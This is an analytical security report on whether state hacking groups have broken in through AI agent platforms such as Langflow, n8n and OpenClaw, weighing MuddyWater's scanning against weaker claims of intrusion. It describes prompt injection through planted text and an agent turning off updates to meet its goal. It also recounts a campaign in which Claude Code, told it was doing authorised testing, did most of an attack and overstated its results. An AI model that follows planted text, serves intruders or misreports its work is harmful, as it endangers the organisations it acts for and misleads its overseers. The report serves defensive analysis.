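An intruder gains from controlling an agent when the agent holds keys that the intruder would not otherwise find in the same place. The engineer might log in to the payroll service once a month and confirm each login on her phone, so malware on her laptop would have to wait for her to do so. If her assistant has a payroll token that stays valid, the intruder can use it at once. An intruder gains more from a shared workflow server, because one break-in yields the keys of everyone who uses it.

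The gain also depends on what access the intruder already has. An assistant that reads only the engineer's mail offers almost nothing new to someone who already controls her laptop, but it could expose her whole mailbox to someone who can only send her an email.

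## Have state hackers used agent platforms to break in?

In one public case, researchers have named both a state group, MuddyWater, and the agent platforms it was interested in, Langflow and n8n. MuddyWater works for Iran's intelligence ministry. In early 2026, its operators apparently searched the internet for servers running either program with a known flaw. News reports say they also broke into networks through Langflow, but the published evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for the search.

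### What the operators left on their server

The case came to light because the operators had mistakenly left the files on their rented server in the Netherlands readable by outsiders. Ctrl-Alt-Intel's *MuddyWater Exposed*, published on 4 March 2026, described the operation, and other security firms summarised the findings.

*MuddyWater Expuesto* (Mikhalov, 2026), a digest by the security firm SOC Prime, reconstructs the attack step by step, and Langflow does not appear in any of the steps. The operators used an automated scanner to look for flaws in products such as Fortinet's firewalls. They tried common passwords on the webmail of organisations in Israel, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. They gained initial access to some web servers by inserting commands into database queries. On a compromised Microsoft Exchange mail server, they installed a web shell, a hidden page that lets an intruder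 run commands from a browser. They also adapted an attack on Fortinet firewalls to give themselves an administrator account.

Oasis Security's *Multi-Stage Cyber Campaign Targeting Middle Eastern Critical Sectors*, published on 14 April 2026, reports that the operators scanned more than 12,000 systems for five recently published flaws. One was in Langflow and one in n8n. The others were in a toolkit for building websites, a mail server and a program for managing computers remotely. The firm has evidence of "large-scale reconnaissance" for all five. It says the operators then attacked selected targets, but doesn't say which of the flaws they used.

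Oasis Security calls the guessing of webmail passwords "a primary intrusion vector" and shows that it worked against an Egyptian firefighting company. The operators also stole data from an Egyptian aviation organisation. Their server held about 200 files, including passport and visa records, payroll data, credit card details and internal documents. Oasis Security does not link this theft to a particular way in, so the theft can't count as a break-in through Langflow.

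### Did MuddyWater get in through Langflow?

The claim that MuddyWater had broken into networks through Langflow reached most readers in May. The Hacker News (2026), citing Ctrl-Alt-Intel, reported that the group had exploited CVE-2025-34291, a Langflow flaw, "to obtain initial access to target networks", but named no victim. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds Trend Micro Apex One and Langflow* repeated the claim and warned that when a state group uses a flaw "in real intrusions", anyone who hasn't patched should assume they may already have a problem. SOC Prime's *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026), the English version of Mikhalov's digest, describes broad scanning "followed by exploitation" but doesn't link any break-in to Langflow.

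CISA added the Langflow flaw to its catalogue on 21 May, citing evidence of active exploitation, and gave federal agencies until 4 June to install the fix. The listing shows that somebody had at least tried the attack, but not that it succeeded, because CISA counts attempts as well as successes, though not mere scanning. On the same day, it listed a flaw in a Trend Micro product for which the maker had reported "at least one instance of an attempt". The catalogue also doesn't name attackers. The attacker in the Langflow case may not have been MuddyWater, because VulnCheck had evidence of real attacks through the Langflow flaw in January, six weeks before Ctrl-Alt-Intel published.

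Exploiting either flaw takes more than finding a vulnerable server, which is another reason for caution. A scanner can find Langflow servers with the weak settings, but the published attack also needs a logged-in user to open a malicious page. Scan results on MuddyWater's server reportedly marked more than 50 Langflow systems as vulnerable. To break into each one by the published method, the hackers would still have had to trick one of its users. The n8n flaw, CVE-2025-68613, lets a person who can already edit workflows run commands on the server, so a stranger first needs an account.

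MuddyWater could well have broken in through an agent platform. It has long sent people malicious links, and it could guess n8n passwords as it does webmail passwords. The scanning is well documented, and the published evidence makes some attempts to exploit Langflow likely. Successful entry is possible, but no public account includes details that outsiders could check, such as a victim's server logs showing the intruders' commands.

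Even if the scanning led to no break-ins, it shows that a state group had started looking for Langflow, an AI workflow builder, as well as mail servers and remote-management programs. Oasis Security first noticed the activity in early February, about two months after the Langflow flaw became public. The operators seem to have treated Langflow like their other targets, as an internet-facing server with a recent flaw. Neither Oasis Security nor Mikhalov describes any attempt to plant text for a model to read or to publish a malicious add-on.

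### One operation or two?

Ctrl-Alt-Intel and Oasis Security almost certainly described the same operation. SecuriTricks' *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) lists the technical traces from Ctrl-Alt-Intel's investigation, including the internet address of the server that Oasis Security analysed. Two customers can rent the same address at different times, but both accounts also describe a password-guessing script with the same file name. The programs that Oasis Security found for sending commands to compromised machines also communicate similarly to ArenaC2, a program recovered in Ctrl-Alt-Intel's investigation.

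The second report is therefore only limited confirmation of the first. Two teams reached similar conclusions from the same files, which makes a misreading less likely. But both reports lack anything the files did not record, such as what happened on a victim's Langflow server.

Ctrl-Alt-Intel names MuddyWater in its report's title, while Oasis Security says only that the methods are "consistent with MuddyWater". Oasis's caution is reasonable because much of its case rests on control programs that communicate in ways researchers had already associated with the group, and another group could copy or obtain such programs.

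Better evidence comes from victims' computers. Ctrl-Alt-Intel had linked the operators to Tsundere, malware that looks up the address of its control server on the Ethereum blockchain, so the operators can switch servers when defenders block one. *The Water Is So Muddy That You Can’t See Clearly* (k3yp0d, 2026), a researcher's blog post that draws on data from the security firm SentinelOne, reports the same link in cases where a Tsundere infection came first and someone using known MuddyWater servers and tools then took over the machine. This evidence doesn't depend on the server in the Netherlands. However, k3yp0d also describes Tsundere as part of criminal activity, so finding it on a computer does not by itself point to Iran.

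The link between MuddyWater and the Iranian government is firmer than either of these. CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against Global Government and Commercial Networks*, a 2022 advisory issued with the FBI, US Cyber Command and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the group government-sponsored. MITRE ATT&CK's *MuddyWater*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups, describes it as part of Iran's intelligence ministry and active since at least 2017. The group's victims have included telecommunications companies, local governments, defence organisations, and oil and gas companies.

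The claim that Iran broke into companies through an AI platform requires three things to be true. The evidence is strong that MuddyWater works for Iran, fairly strong that it ran this server, and weak that it entered anyone's network through Langflow.

### Russia, China and North Korea

As of early October 2026, no government or security firm appears to have publicly tied a Russian or Chinese state group to a break-in through an agent platform. SecurityScorecard matched some OpenClaw addresses to servers once used by Russia's APT28, but the match does not tie the group to such a break-in.

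According to VPNCentral's *Fancy Bear server exposure reveals stolen credentials*, the security firm Hunt.io found an open folder in January 2026 on a server linked to the Russian group APT28, also called Fancy Bear. The folder held data from stolen mailboxes and a toolkit for attacking Roundcube, a widely used webmail program, rather than an agent platform. The operation targeted government and military organisations in Europe. A group that wants officials' correspondence can attack the mail server directly, as the operators of the Dutch server also tried to do, without looking for an AI assistant that reads the mail.

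The closest North Korean groups have come to using agents to break in is tampering with code packages such as Axios, which a coding agent may install for its owner. Those attacks would have worked equally well on a programmer who installed the packages by hand. Google attributed the Axios attack to a North Korean group, but that doesn't establish that the group meant to target agents.

MuddyWater has used simpler methods elsewhere. Rapid7, a security firm, investigated an intrusion in which the attackers contacted staff over Microsoft Teams, persuaded them to share their screens, and used the sessions to collect passwords and get past the second login step. The attackers posed as the ransomware group Chaos, but Rapid7 concluded with "moderate confidence" that they were linked to MuddyWater, based partly on a certificate used to sign their software and on the servers they controlled.

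### When the AI works for the intruder

Several reports of state hacking with AI describe intruders who ran the agents or models themselves. These cases are easy to mistake for attacks on agent platforms because both involve the same products.

The best-known case is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state group it calls GTG-1002. The operators connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools and directed it at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told the model that it was working for a security firm on authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. It said that a small number of the attempts succeeded. The model's reports also overstated its results, sometimes listing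 passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and it published no list of addresses or files that victims could search for, so outside researchers had little to check.

Ukraine's computer emergency response team described a smaller example in July 2025. Malware called LameHug sent requests to a freely available language model hosted on Hugging Face and ran the commands it returned. The team linked the malware to APT28 with moderate confidence. The model was again a tool the attackers used, and the attack could have worked on Windows computers with no AI software installed.

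| Case | Group, and who named it | Confidence | Way in, and the part AI software played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch server, early 2026 | MuddyWater, by Ctrl-Alt-Intel | Named outright | Entry through Langflow claimed, with no victim named |
| The same server | MuddyWater, by Oasis Security | "Consistent with" | Password guessing; scans for Langflow and n8n |
| Fake ransomware attack | MuddyWater, by Rapid7 | Moderate | Deception of staff over Teams |
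| Webmail toolkit, January 2026 | Fancy Bear, by Hunt.io | Linked to the group | Attacks on Roundcube |
| Axios, March 2026 | North Korean group, by Google | Attributed | Tampered package that coding agents may install |
| Drift, August 2025 | No state or known group | None | Tokens stolen from a chat agent's maker |
| Campaign using Claude, 2025 | GTG-1002, by Anthropic | High | Claude Code as the intruders' own tool |

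### The attackers nobody has named

Most attacks on agent platforms have not been attributed to anyone. Some have an obvious criminal purpose. Akamai, which runs internet infrastructure, found attackers using the old flaw in Langflow's code-checking function to add servers to a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that can flood websites with traffic. A botnet is of little use to spies because it attracts attention.

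Other attacks are harder to attribute. In September 2026, VulnCheck's decoys recorded the first known attacks through CVE-2026-0768, a Langflow flaw that can give an intruder full control of the server. Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* quotes the firm's Caitlin Condon as reporting more than 50 detections in one morning. The flaw had been public since January, but no attack code had been published, so somebody had either worked out the attack themselves or obtained it privately. That is weaker evidence of a well-funded group than it once was, because the attackers who hit Sysdig's decoys built a working attack from an advisory in about 20 hours.

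An intruder's apparent motive can be misleading. A criminal who steals keys may sell them to a government, and a state group may pose as criminals, as MuddyWater did with its false ransomware attack. Reiter and colleagues judged that both intruders on their Langflow decoys wanted money. They are probably right about the one who mined cryptocurrency, but the other stole passwords and keys, which is also how an espionage operation might begin.

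Decoys have another weakness as a way of finding spies. VulnCheck's decoys detect only people who attack whatever systems they find. MuddyWater's scan of 12,000 systems could have reached one of these decoys and looked like any other scan from a rented server. A group targeting one particular ministry would have no reason to touch a decoy.

### How much does silence prove?

Few victims publish details of how they were hacked. In the United States, listed companies must disclose a cyber incident that is important to investors, but a quiet theft of emails may not qualify, and the rules don't require technical details. Ministries disclose less, so the public may learn that a foreign group read an agency's email but never find out whether the group got in through a firewall, a password or a workflow server.

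Investigators sometimes don't know whether a break-in began on an agent platform. Suppose an intruder enters a Langflow server, copies the key to a cloud account and uses it from elsewhere a month later. The cloud provider's logs show a valid key and an unfamiliar address, so the investigators record a stolen credential. They would need the Langflow server's logs to trace the theft. But one intruder on VulnCheck's decoys switched off the audit log, and Eykholt and colleagues found that commercial agents did not always record what they had done. Break-ins through agent platforms may therefore already appear in the statistics as stolen credentials.

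Attribution is slow even when the evidence survives. Russia's foreign intelligence service began distributing tampered SolarWinds updates in March 2020. A security firm discovered them that December, and the US government formally named the service as responsible in April 2021, about 13 months after the first updates went out. On that timetable, a spy who entered a network through an OpenClaw assistant in March 2026 would be named in April 2027.

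Publicly known cases overrepresent careless groups and provide little evidence about careful ones. Investigators learned about the Dutch server and the Fancy Bear toolkit because the operators left folders open.

Security firms, however, have a commercial incentive to report state involvement, because they sell protection and a state group's name attracts more attention than an anonymous scan does. Security Affairs repeated Ctrl-Alt-Intel's claim about Langflow and wrote of "real intrusions", though Oasis Security's analysis shows only scanning for that flaw. But firms lose credibility when they blame the wrong government, which may be why Oasis Security and Rapid7 chose careful wording. A firm's commercial interest is a reason to check what it observed before accepting its headline, but it doesn't make the observation false.

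A simple calculation shows how much silence can rule out. Suppose that state groups have made *n* break-ins through agent platforms, and that each has a chance *q* of becoming public within a year, with both the group and the platform identified. If the cases are independent, the chance of hearing about none of them is:

(1 − *q*)^*n*

Nobody knows *q*, the chance that any one such break-in would be publicly confirmed. If *q* were 2%, the chance of seeing no confirmed case would be 82% after 10 break-ins, 13% after 100 and 2% after 200. If *q* were 0.5%, it would still be 61% after 100. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore some evidence against hundreds of such break-ins, but almost none against a dozen.

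The cases are not really independent either, because one open folder can reveal a whole campaign and a careful group can keep all its victims hidden. For the same average chance of discovery, this makes it more likely that no case is discovered than the formula gives. A dozen break-ins at ministries, or at companies whose software many others install, could also matter more than hundreds of careless ones.

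## How does exposure through agents compare with older ways in?

Researchers have found intruders exploiting far more flaws in older kinds of software than in agent platforms. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 28 of them were in AI products. The counts for the four largest categories come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Website content systems are programs for publishing web pages, such as WordPress. Edge devices are equipment at the border of a network, such as firewalls, routers and VPN gateways.

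| Category | Newly exploited flaws | Share of 495 |
|---|---|---|
| Website content systems | 163 | 32.9% |
| Edge devices | 68 | 13.7% |
| Operating systems | 44 | 8.9% |
| Server software | 40 | 8.1% |
| AI products | 28 | 5.7% |
| Everything else | 152 | 30.7% |

Even 5.7% is too high for agents, because the AI category covers almost anything used to build or run AI. Of the 18 products or makers VulnCheck names in it, only about six are agent platforms: OpenClaw, PraisonAI, and the workflow builders Langflow, n8n, Dify and Flowise. Among the others, Ollama runs language models on a person's own computer, MLflow keeps records of model training, and Ray spreads heavy computing work over many machines. Another, Majordomo, appears to be a home-automation program.

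There is no published count for each product. But if every product on the list had at least one exploited flaw, the six agent platforms had 6 to 16 of the 28, or about 1% to 3% of all 495. Langflow could account for most of those, since VulnCheck's list gained eleven Langflow flaws between January and mid-August.

Intruders may attack AI products more persistently than the small count suggests. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks through 10 of the 28 AI flaws (36%) and 51 of the other 467 (11%). But the firm chooses which products to run as decoys and has paid close attention to Langflow, so the difference may reflect those decisions as much as the intruders' interests.

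### How breaches begin

Two large annual studies record how intruders first got in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools data on more than 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and security firms. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google-owned Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of the firm's investigations in 2025.

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
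|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing messages | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Stolen or misused passwords | 13% | 9% |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% (phone only) |
| Access passed on by another intruder | Not listed | 10% |
| Compromised websites and malicious adverts | Not listed | 8% |
| Insiders | Left out | 6% |
| Break-in at another company | 48%, overlapping with other rows | 5% |
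| Other | Not listed | 13% |

Software flaws rank first in both studies, but misused logins play a part in more breaches than the table shows. Their share rose from 13% to 39% when Verizon counted misuse at any stage of a breach.

Verizon's count of supplier breaches includes any breach that involved an outside company, even if the company's only part was to sell a flawed product. Mandiant counts only cases in which an intruder broke into one organisation and used that access to reach another.

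Neither study has a category for agents. Verizon cites the Drift thefts, in which intruders took tokens from the maker of a chat agent, as an example of a supplier breach. Mandiant lists the group behind those thefts among those it encountered most often in the Americas. A break-in through a hijacked assistant would probably also be counted under an existing category.

These figures mostly describe criminals. Verizon found state-affiliated groups in close to 15% of breaches. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025 were espionage groups, twice the previous year's share.

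Spies may prefer to get in through software flaws, judging by the industry figures in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Espionage was a motive in 21% of breaches in education and 15% in manufacturing, and software flaws were the way in for 34% and 38%. In finance and healthcare, espionage was a motive in only 3% and 2% of breaches, and software flaws were the way in for 22% and 20%. Four industries are too few to prove that spies have this preference, and manufacturers may just be slower to patch.

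### How known state campaigns began

Individual campaigns are better evidence of what state groups do. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and reached call records and the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries reported that the group had exploited known flaws in network equipment from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. One of the Cisco flaws dated from 2018, and the agencies had not seen the group use any flaws that the makers didn't yet know about. Earlier that year, Cisco's investigators had found that the intruders usually logged in to its equipment with stolen passwords.

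Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that kept access to American critical infrastructure for years, also favoured entering through equipment at the network's border. In one case described by US agencies, it probably got in through an unpatched Fortinet firewall. It then mostly used valid logins and tools already on the victims' systems. It relayed its traffic through outdated home and office routers to hide where it was connecting from.

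SolarWinds' customers let in Russia's foreign intelligence service by following standard security advice to install the company's updates. The intruders had tampered with the process that turned SolarWinds' source code into a finished program, so the company signed the altered version as its own. That version contained a backdoor that stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting its operators. The acting head of CISA said in early 2021 that about 30% of the campaign's known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. The intruders had reached those victims in other ways, including by guessing passwords.

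State groups have also used stolen keys, weak passwords and remote-management tools. In December 2024, the US Treasury disclosed that Chinese state hackers had obtained a key to a remote-support service run by BeyondTrust. They used the key to enter staff computers and read unclassified documents. In late 2023, the Russian service behind the SolarWinds attack guessed the password of an old test account at Microsoft. It then took over an old test program that still had broad permissions and used them to read senior managers' email. Both cases resemble an attack on an agent, because the intruders used software with standing permissions to reach the data, but neither involved AI.

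A Chinese group that Mandiant investigated in 2025 combined several of these methods. It installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network appliances that can't run ordinary security software. It used valid passwords, probably captured on the same appliances, to enter the servers that host an organisation's virtual machines. It copied the machines that held the organisation's logins and searched the copies while they were switched off, which avoided setting off alarms. It also read the mailboxes of administrators, developers and people whose work interested the Chinese government. The group reached those mailboxes without going through an AI assistant, though an assistant with access to them might have offered a quicker way in.

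North Korea has placed its own people in IT jobs at companies, and they made up most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's cases.

### What the counts leave out

A count of exploited flaws doesn't measure how many organisations intruders entered. Salt Typhoon got into several of America's largest telecommunications companies using only a handful of old flaws, while exploiting dozens of flaws in obscure WordPress add-ons may lead to little more than spam pages.

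The counts also depend on who is looking for attacks. Patchstack and Wordfence, two WordPress security firms, were the first to report attacks on 90 of the 495 flaws. VulnCheck links the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to these and similar firms, which began cataloguing many more flaws in WordPress add-ons. Some of the increase in exploited flaws in AI products may have a similar cause, since researchers only recently started watching those products closely.

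The edge category also includes very different devices. VulnCheck's *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026) covers 181 edge-device flaws with new evidence of attacks in 2025. Of these, 72 were in wireless routers, many of them inexpensive home models, and only 22 were in firewalls. A ministry is unlikely to depend on a home router, though its staff may connect through one.

WordPress alone runs hundreds of millions of websites, whereas Censys found nearly 268,000 exposed AI systems in October. Twenty-eight exploited flaws is a lot for so few systems, so an average exposed AI server may be in more danger than an average website, even though website content systems account for nearly six times as many exploited flaws.

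Flaw catalogues leave out most attacks that are specific to agents. An entry normally describes a fault in a particular product, which the maker can fix. EchoLeak has an entry, but a model's general tendency to follow planted text wouldn't qualify, and neither would a malicious skill or a stolen token. Mandiant classifies a break-in as an exploit only if the flaw has a catalogue number, so it would probably file a successful prompt injection under "other". But stolen passwords and deceptive phone calls have no entries either, so VulnCheck's list also leaves out many of the older ways in.

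The timing of the data matters even more. Verizon's breach data ends on 31 October 2025, before OpenClaw's first release, and Mandiant's investigation data ends two months later. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", but that judgement is weak evidence about assistants that spread in 2026.

VulnCheck's figures are more recent, but they are also weighted towards older products, because evidence of attacks on those products has had more time to appear. The median flaw on its list for the first half of 2026 had been public for 80 days before such evidence appeared, and about 30% had been public for more than a year. More agent platform flaws that are already public will probably be added to the list.

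### Putting numbers into the accounting

We can also compare agents with edge devices by roughly estimating the number of reachable systems, the chance of compromise and the value of what an intruder could reach through them. The figure of 268,000 exposed AI systems comes from Censys and includes some products other than agents. The other numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 2 million business firewalls and VPN gateways face the internet, and a state group can get into 1% of them in a year. It can get into 2% of the AI systems, because their owners are less careful. A system is worth 100 to the group if it belongs to an organisation the group wants to spy on, and nothing otherwise. Such organisations own 10% of the firewalls and gateways and 5% of the AI systems, so the average value is 10 for a firewall or gateway and 5 for an AI system.

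Expected access is then 2,000,000 × 1% × 10 = 200,000 for edge devices and 268,000 × 2% × 5 = 26,800 for AI systems. The next table changes one assumption about the AI systems at a time.

| Assumption about AI systems | Expected access | Compared with edge devices |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 26,800 | 13% |
| Twice as many within reach | 53,600 | 27% |
| 10% chance of compromise, not 2% | 134,000 | 67% |
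| Wanted organisations own 50%, not 5% | 268,000 | 134% |
| Wanted organisations own 0.5%, not 5% | 2,680 | 1% |

The comparison depends most on who owns the exposed systems. Exposed AI systems are negligible if 0.5% of them belong to organisations that state hackers want to get into, but more important than all the edge devices together if 50% do. Repeated scans have narrowed the estimate of how many copies are exposed, and the chance of compromise probably varies less than ownership does. But nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for how many exposed agent platforms belong to ministries, their suppliers or other likely targets. A scan of a rented server often shows only the hosting company.

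The example ignores the likely link between an organisation's value and its security, which probably makes agents look more dangerous than they are.

It also leaves out agents that an intruder can reach only through planted text. Li and colleagues put OpenClaw's monthly users at over three million, more than ten times the number of exposed AI systems. If a group could hijack 2% of these users' assistants in a year, and 5% of those belonged to organisations it was targeting, the expected access would be 300,000, 50% more than for the edge devices. No evidence outside tests shows so high a rate, but nobody has measured the real one.

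### Are agents a different kind of weakness?

Some researchers think agents have a weakness that no update will remove. Li and colleagues describe planted text as an "authorization bypass" once an agent meets Willison's three conditions for data theft. A stranger who can't get the owner's password can then make the agent take an action that requires it.

Li and colleagues also believe that the conflict between ease of use and security is built into agents in general. Ordinary people can use OpenClaw because it takes orders through chat, has access to the whole computer and installs skills from an open marketplace. These design choices also led to its most serious vulnerabilities. None of the eight platforms they compared both ran mainly on the owner's machine and offered security fit for a large company.

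The strongest argument that agents give intruders more ways in is that an agent does not reliably separate data from instructions and acts with authority its owner delegated in advance. A maker can fix a firewall's flaw with an update, but most defences against text planted for an agent to read only make an attack less likely to succeed.

Both features have precedents. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described how a user could make a compiler, a program that translates source code, overwrite a company's billing records. The compiler had permission to write to the file containing them, but the user did not. Hardy called such a program a "confused deputy". Microsoft Office documents can carry small programs called macros, which attackers have abused since the 1990s. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet. It could do so because most documents don't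 need macros, whereas AI assistants often need to act on what they read.

Phishing is a closer precedent because employees, like agents, read messages from strangers, hold delegated authority, and sometimes do what a message tells them to. Verizon found that human error or deception played a part in 62% of breaches, up slightly from 60% a year earlier, although many organisations now train staff to recognise phishing.

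If agents resemble people in this respect, organisations should expect the weakness to last. But organisations have experience of managing it in people, for example by requiring a second person to approve large payments. Agents are still worse than people in one way, because an attacker can practise on a copy of the agent.

### Or is this how new software usually starts?

Others see agents as another useful product that spread before anyone made it safe. In 2015, a researcher found that anyone on the internet could open about 30,000 databases running the popular program MongoDB. Many of their owners had kept old default settings. In early 2017, criminals wiped tens of thousands of these databases and left ransom notes. Later that year, MongoDB's makers changed the default so that new installations accepted connections only from the machine they ran on. OpenClaw's open control panels followed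 a similar pattern, though its developers required a password or token within about three months of its release.

Internet-connected cameras were also poorly secured at first. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers by trying about 60 common username and password combinations. Its users then flooded websites with traffic from the hijacked devices. Many makers later stopped giving every device the same password, and Britain banned the practice in 2024.

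If agents follow this pattern, the worst faults will become rarer as makers choose safer defaults. Some of Li and colleagues' evidence fits this view. They found that OpenClaw's contributors wrote code faster than the project could organise its security, and that a public tracker gained nine entries for it in four days in March. Projects can correct such problems with time and money. Newer models also resist planted text much better than older ones did.

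But an ordinary early phase can last for years and still be useful to spies. In May 2025, more than eight years after Mirai, Western agencies reported that Russian military intelligence had targeted about 10,000 internet-connected cameras, most of them in Ukraine, to watch aid deliveries. VulnCheck found that 42.5% of the edge-device flaws with new evidence of attacks in 2025 affected devices that their makers no longer supported or had probably abandoned. Owners can replace an n8n server more easily than a router, but they may forget that they have one.

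The two views partly concern different weaknesses. Missing logins and open panels look like ordinary early insecurity, while text planted for an agent to read is the strongest evidence that agents differ in kind from older software. Even if far fewer panels were exposed, it might still be unsafe to let an agent read a stranger's email.

### The cheapest way in

A state group has limited staff and many targets, so it has good reason to use the cheapest method that works. An agent helps it only as far as it lowers the cost of getting in:

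saving = cost of the cheapest older way in − cost of getting in through the agent

An agent saves intruders work only if getting in through it takes less work than the older ways. Suppose a group needs 20 days of work to get into a network through an agent. The agent saves the group nothing at a company with an unpatched firewall, where the older way takes 5 days. It saves at least 180 days at a ministry where every older way would take at least 200.

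Many organisations are more like that company. Verizon examined scans of more than 13,000 organisations for flaws on CISA's public list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Of the listed flaws with recent attacks, nearly half were attacked almost every day, and about 80% of those had been on the list since before 2024. With so many old openings available, it is not surprising that Salt Typhoon could rely on known flaws, or that MuddyWater mixed password guessing with attacks on ordinary servers.

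However, attackers change their methods when defenders improve. Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while deception by phone became the second most common way in. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) links the decline to better automated controls. Attackers can also switch targets quickly. According to SecurityWeek, edge devices and VPNs rose from 3% to 22% of the targets of software exploits between Verizon's 2024 and 2025 reports. Patching firewalls and requiring a second login step could similarly push intruders towards agents.

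Spies also have to consider the risk of discovery, and a careful group may accept more work to stay hidden. BRICKSTORM's operators chose appliances that couldn't run security software. A hijacked AI assistant might be just as hard to notice.

Trying a new method can also take almost no effort. MuddyWater's operators apparently scanned for the Langflow flaw along with four others, and had little reason to check first whether each organisation had an easier way in.

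Agents therefore matter most at organisations that have closed the older ways in. These organisations are probably also better at restricting agents, but only the ones they know about. Verizon found that 67% of people who use AI services on work devices do so through accounts their employer doesn't manage. The figure covers chatbots as well as agents, but it suggests that even a company with well-maintained firewalls may not know which AI software its staff have connected to their mail.

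### Does AI-assisted bug-finding make up for it?

AI can also help developers find flaws before intruders do, including in agent platforms. VulnCheck traced 1,061 catalogued flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence of attacks on 14 of them (1.3%). OpenClaw was one of the products with such a flaw. The firm concludes that access to advanced models is currently more likely to help defenders than attackers.

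VulnCheck compares the 1.3% with an overall rate of 1.4% for the half-year, which *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) describes as lower than in the past. But that rate divides all newly exploited flaws, including very old ones, by the number of newly published ones. It implies about 35,000 new flaws, of which roughly 200, or 0.6%, came under attack within a month. Many of the AI-found flaws had probably been public for longer than that, and there are only 14 cases, so the data don't show whether intruders exploit AI-found flaws more or less often than others.

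The count of 1,061 also includes only flaws that someone disclosed and credited to AI. Intruders who find a flaw with a model's help have no reason to report it, and some are looking for that help. Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 users whom Anthropic had acted against for malicious hacking. Of the break-in methods these users asked about, 32% involved exploiting software flaws.

Finding a software flaw protects users only once the maker fixes it and owners install the fix. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws with AI. VulnCheck could connect only 126 of them, about 0.5%, to published catalogue entries. Others may be waiting for a fix, or may have turned out to be duplicates or minor bugs.

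Owners are already struggling to keep up with fixes. In 2025, the median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 flaws from CISA's list to repair, up from 11 the year before. AI-assisted discovery of flaws will add to that work unless the software updates itself, and an abandoned router will probably never get a fix.

Bug-finding also does little against planted text, which often works without exploiting a bug. If AI makes firewalls and servers much harder to break into while planted text can still manipulate agents, intruders will have fewer ways in overall, but more reason to target the agents.

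## What have governments told organisations that use agents to do?

Governments have mostly responded to agents with advice. China has gone further by restricting OpenClaw at some government agencies and state-owned companies. The United States has ordered its civilian agencies to fix dangerous software flaws faster, and the order applies to agent platforms as it does to other software.

### The Five Eyes guide

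The most detailed advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026. The directorate wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The five countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance.

The agencies believe that agents widen the attack surface, because every tool, data source and memory store an agent uses gives attackers something else to exploit. They sort the risks into five groups:

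- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its job requires, or an intruder steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is unsafe, for example because the system checks an agent's permissions only when it starts.
- **Behaviour:** an agent does something its owner didn't intend. It might turn off security updates because its goal is to avoid restarts, or it might follow planted text.
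- **Structure:** agents and tools depend on one another, so a fault in one can spread.
- **Accountability:** nobody can easily tell which agent or decision caused a bad outcome.

In one of the agencies' invented examples, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An intruder then compromises a minor tool the purchasing agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays discovery. IBM's testers found much the same problem in a real product, whose monitoring ignored the testers' commands because those commands came from a trusted service.

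The agencies' main advice is never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They advise organisations to increase an agent's access and independence gradually. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put resilience, containment and the ability to undo an agent's actions ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

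Some of the more specific recommendations would have made earlier attacks harder. The agencies advise replacing long-lived keys with ones that expire when a job ends, which would leave less to steal for an intruder like the one who robbed Drift's customers. They advise preventing agents from writing to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. They also want system designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They recommend filters and other measures against planted text, but say only that input controls can "partially mitigate" such risks.

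Taken literally, the limit to non-sensitive tasks rules out much of what people want an assistant for. The business owner's agent reads her suppliers' prices, and her mailbox probably also receives password-reset links. The agencies say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some of their readers would have to withdraw agents they already use. The guide also contains more than 100 recommendations. A large bank could assign a team to them, but a small supplier to a ministry could not, and a spy may find the supplier easier to break into. Such a firm could reasonably start by giving each agent the least access it needs, the rule the agencies call critical.

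The agencies write of "malicious actors" throughout and name no state group. Their scenarios are invented, and they say intelligence about threats to agents is still developing. The guide is good evidence that six government agencies consider agents risky, but it doesn't show that state hackers have attacked any agents. The agencies may know of cases they can't publish.

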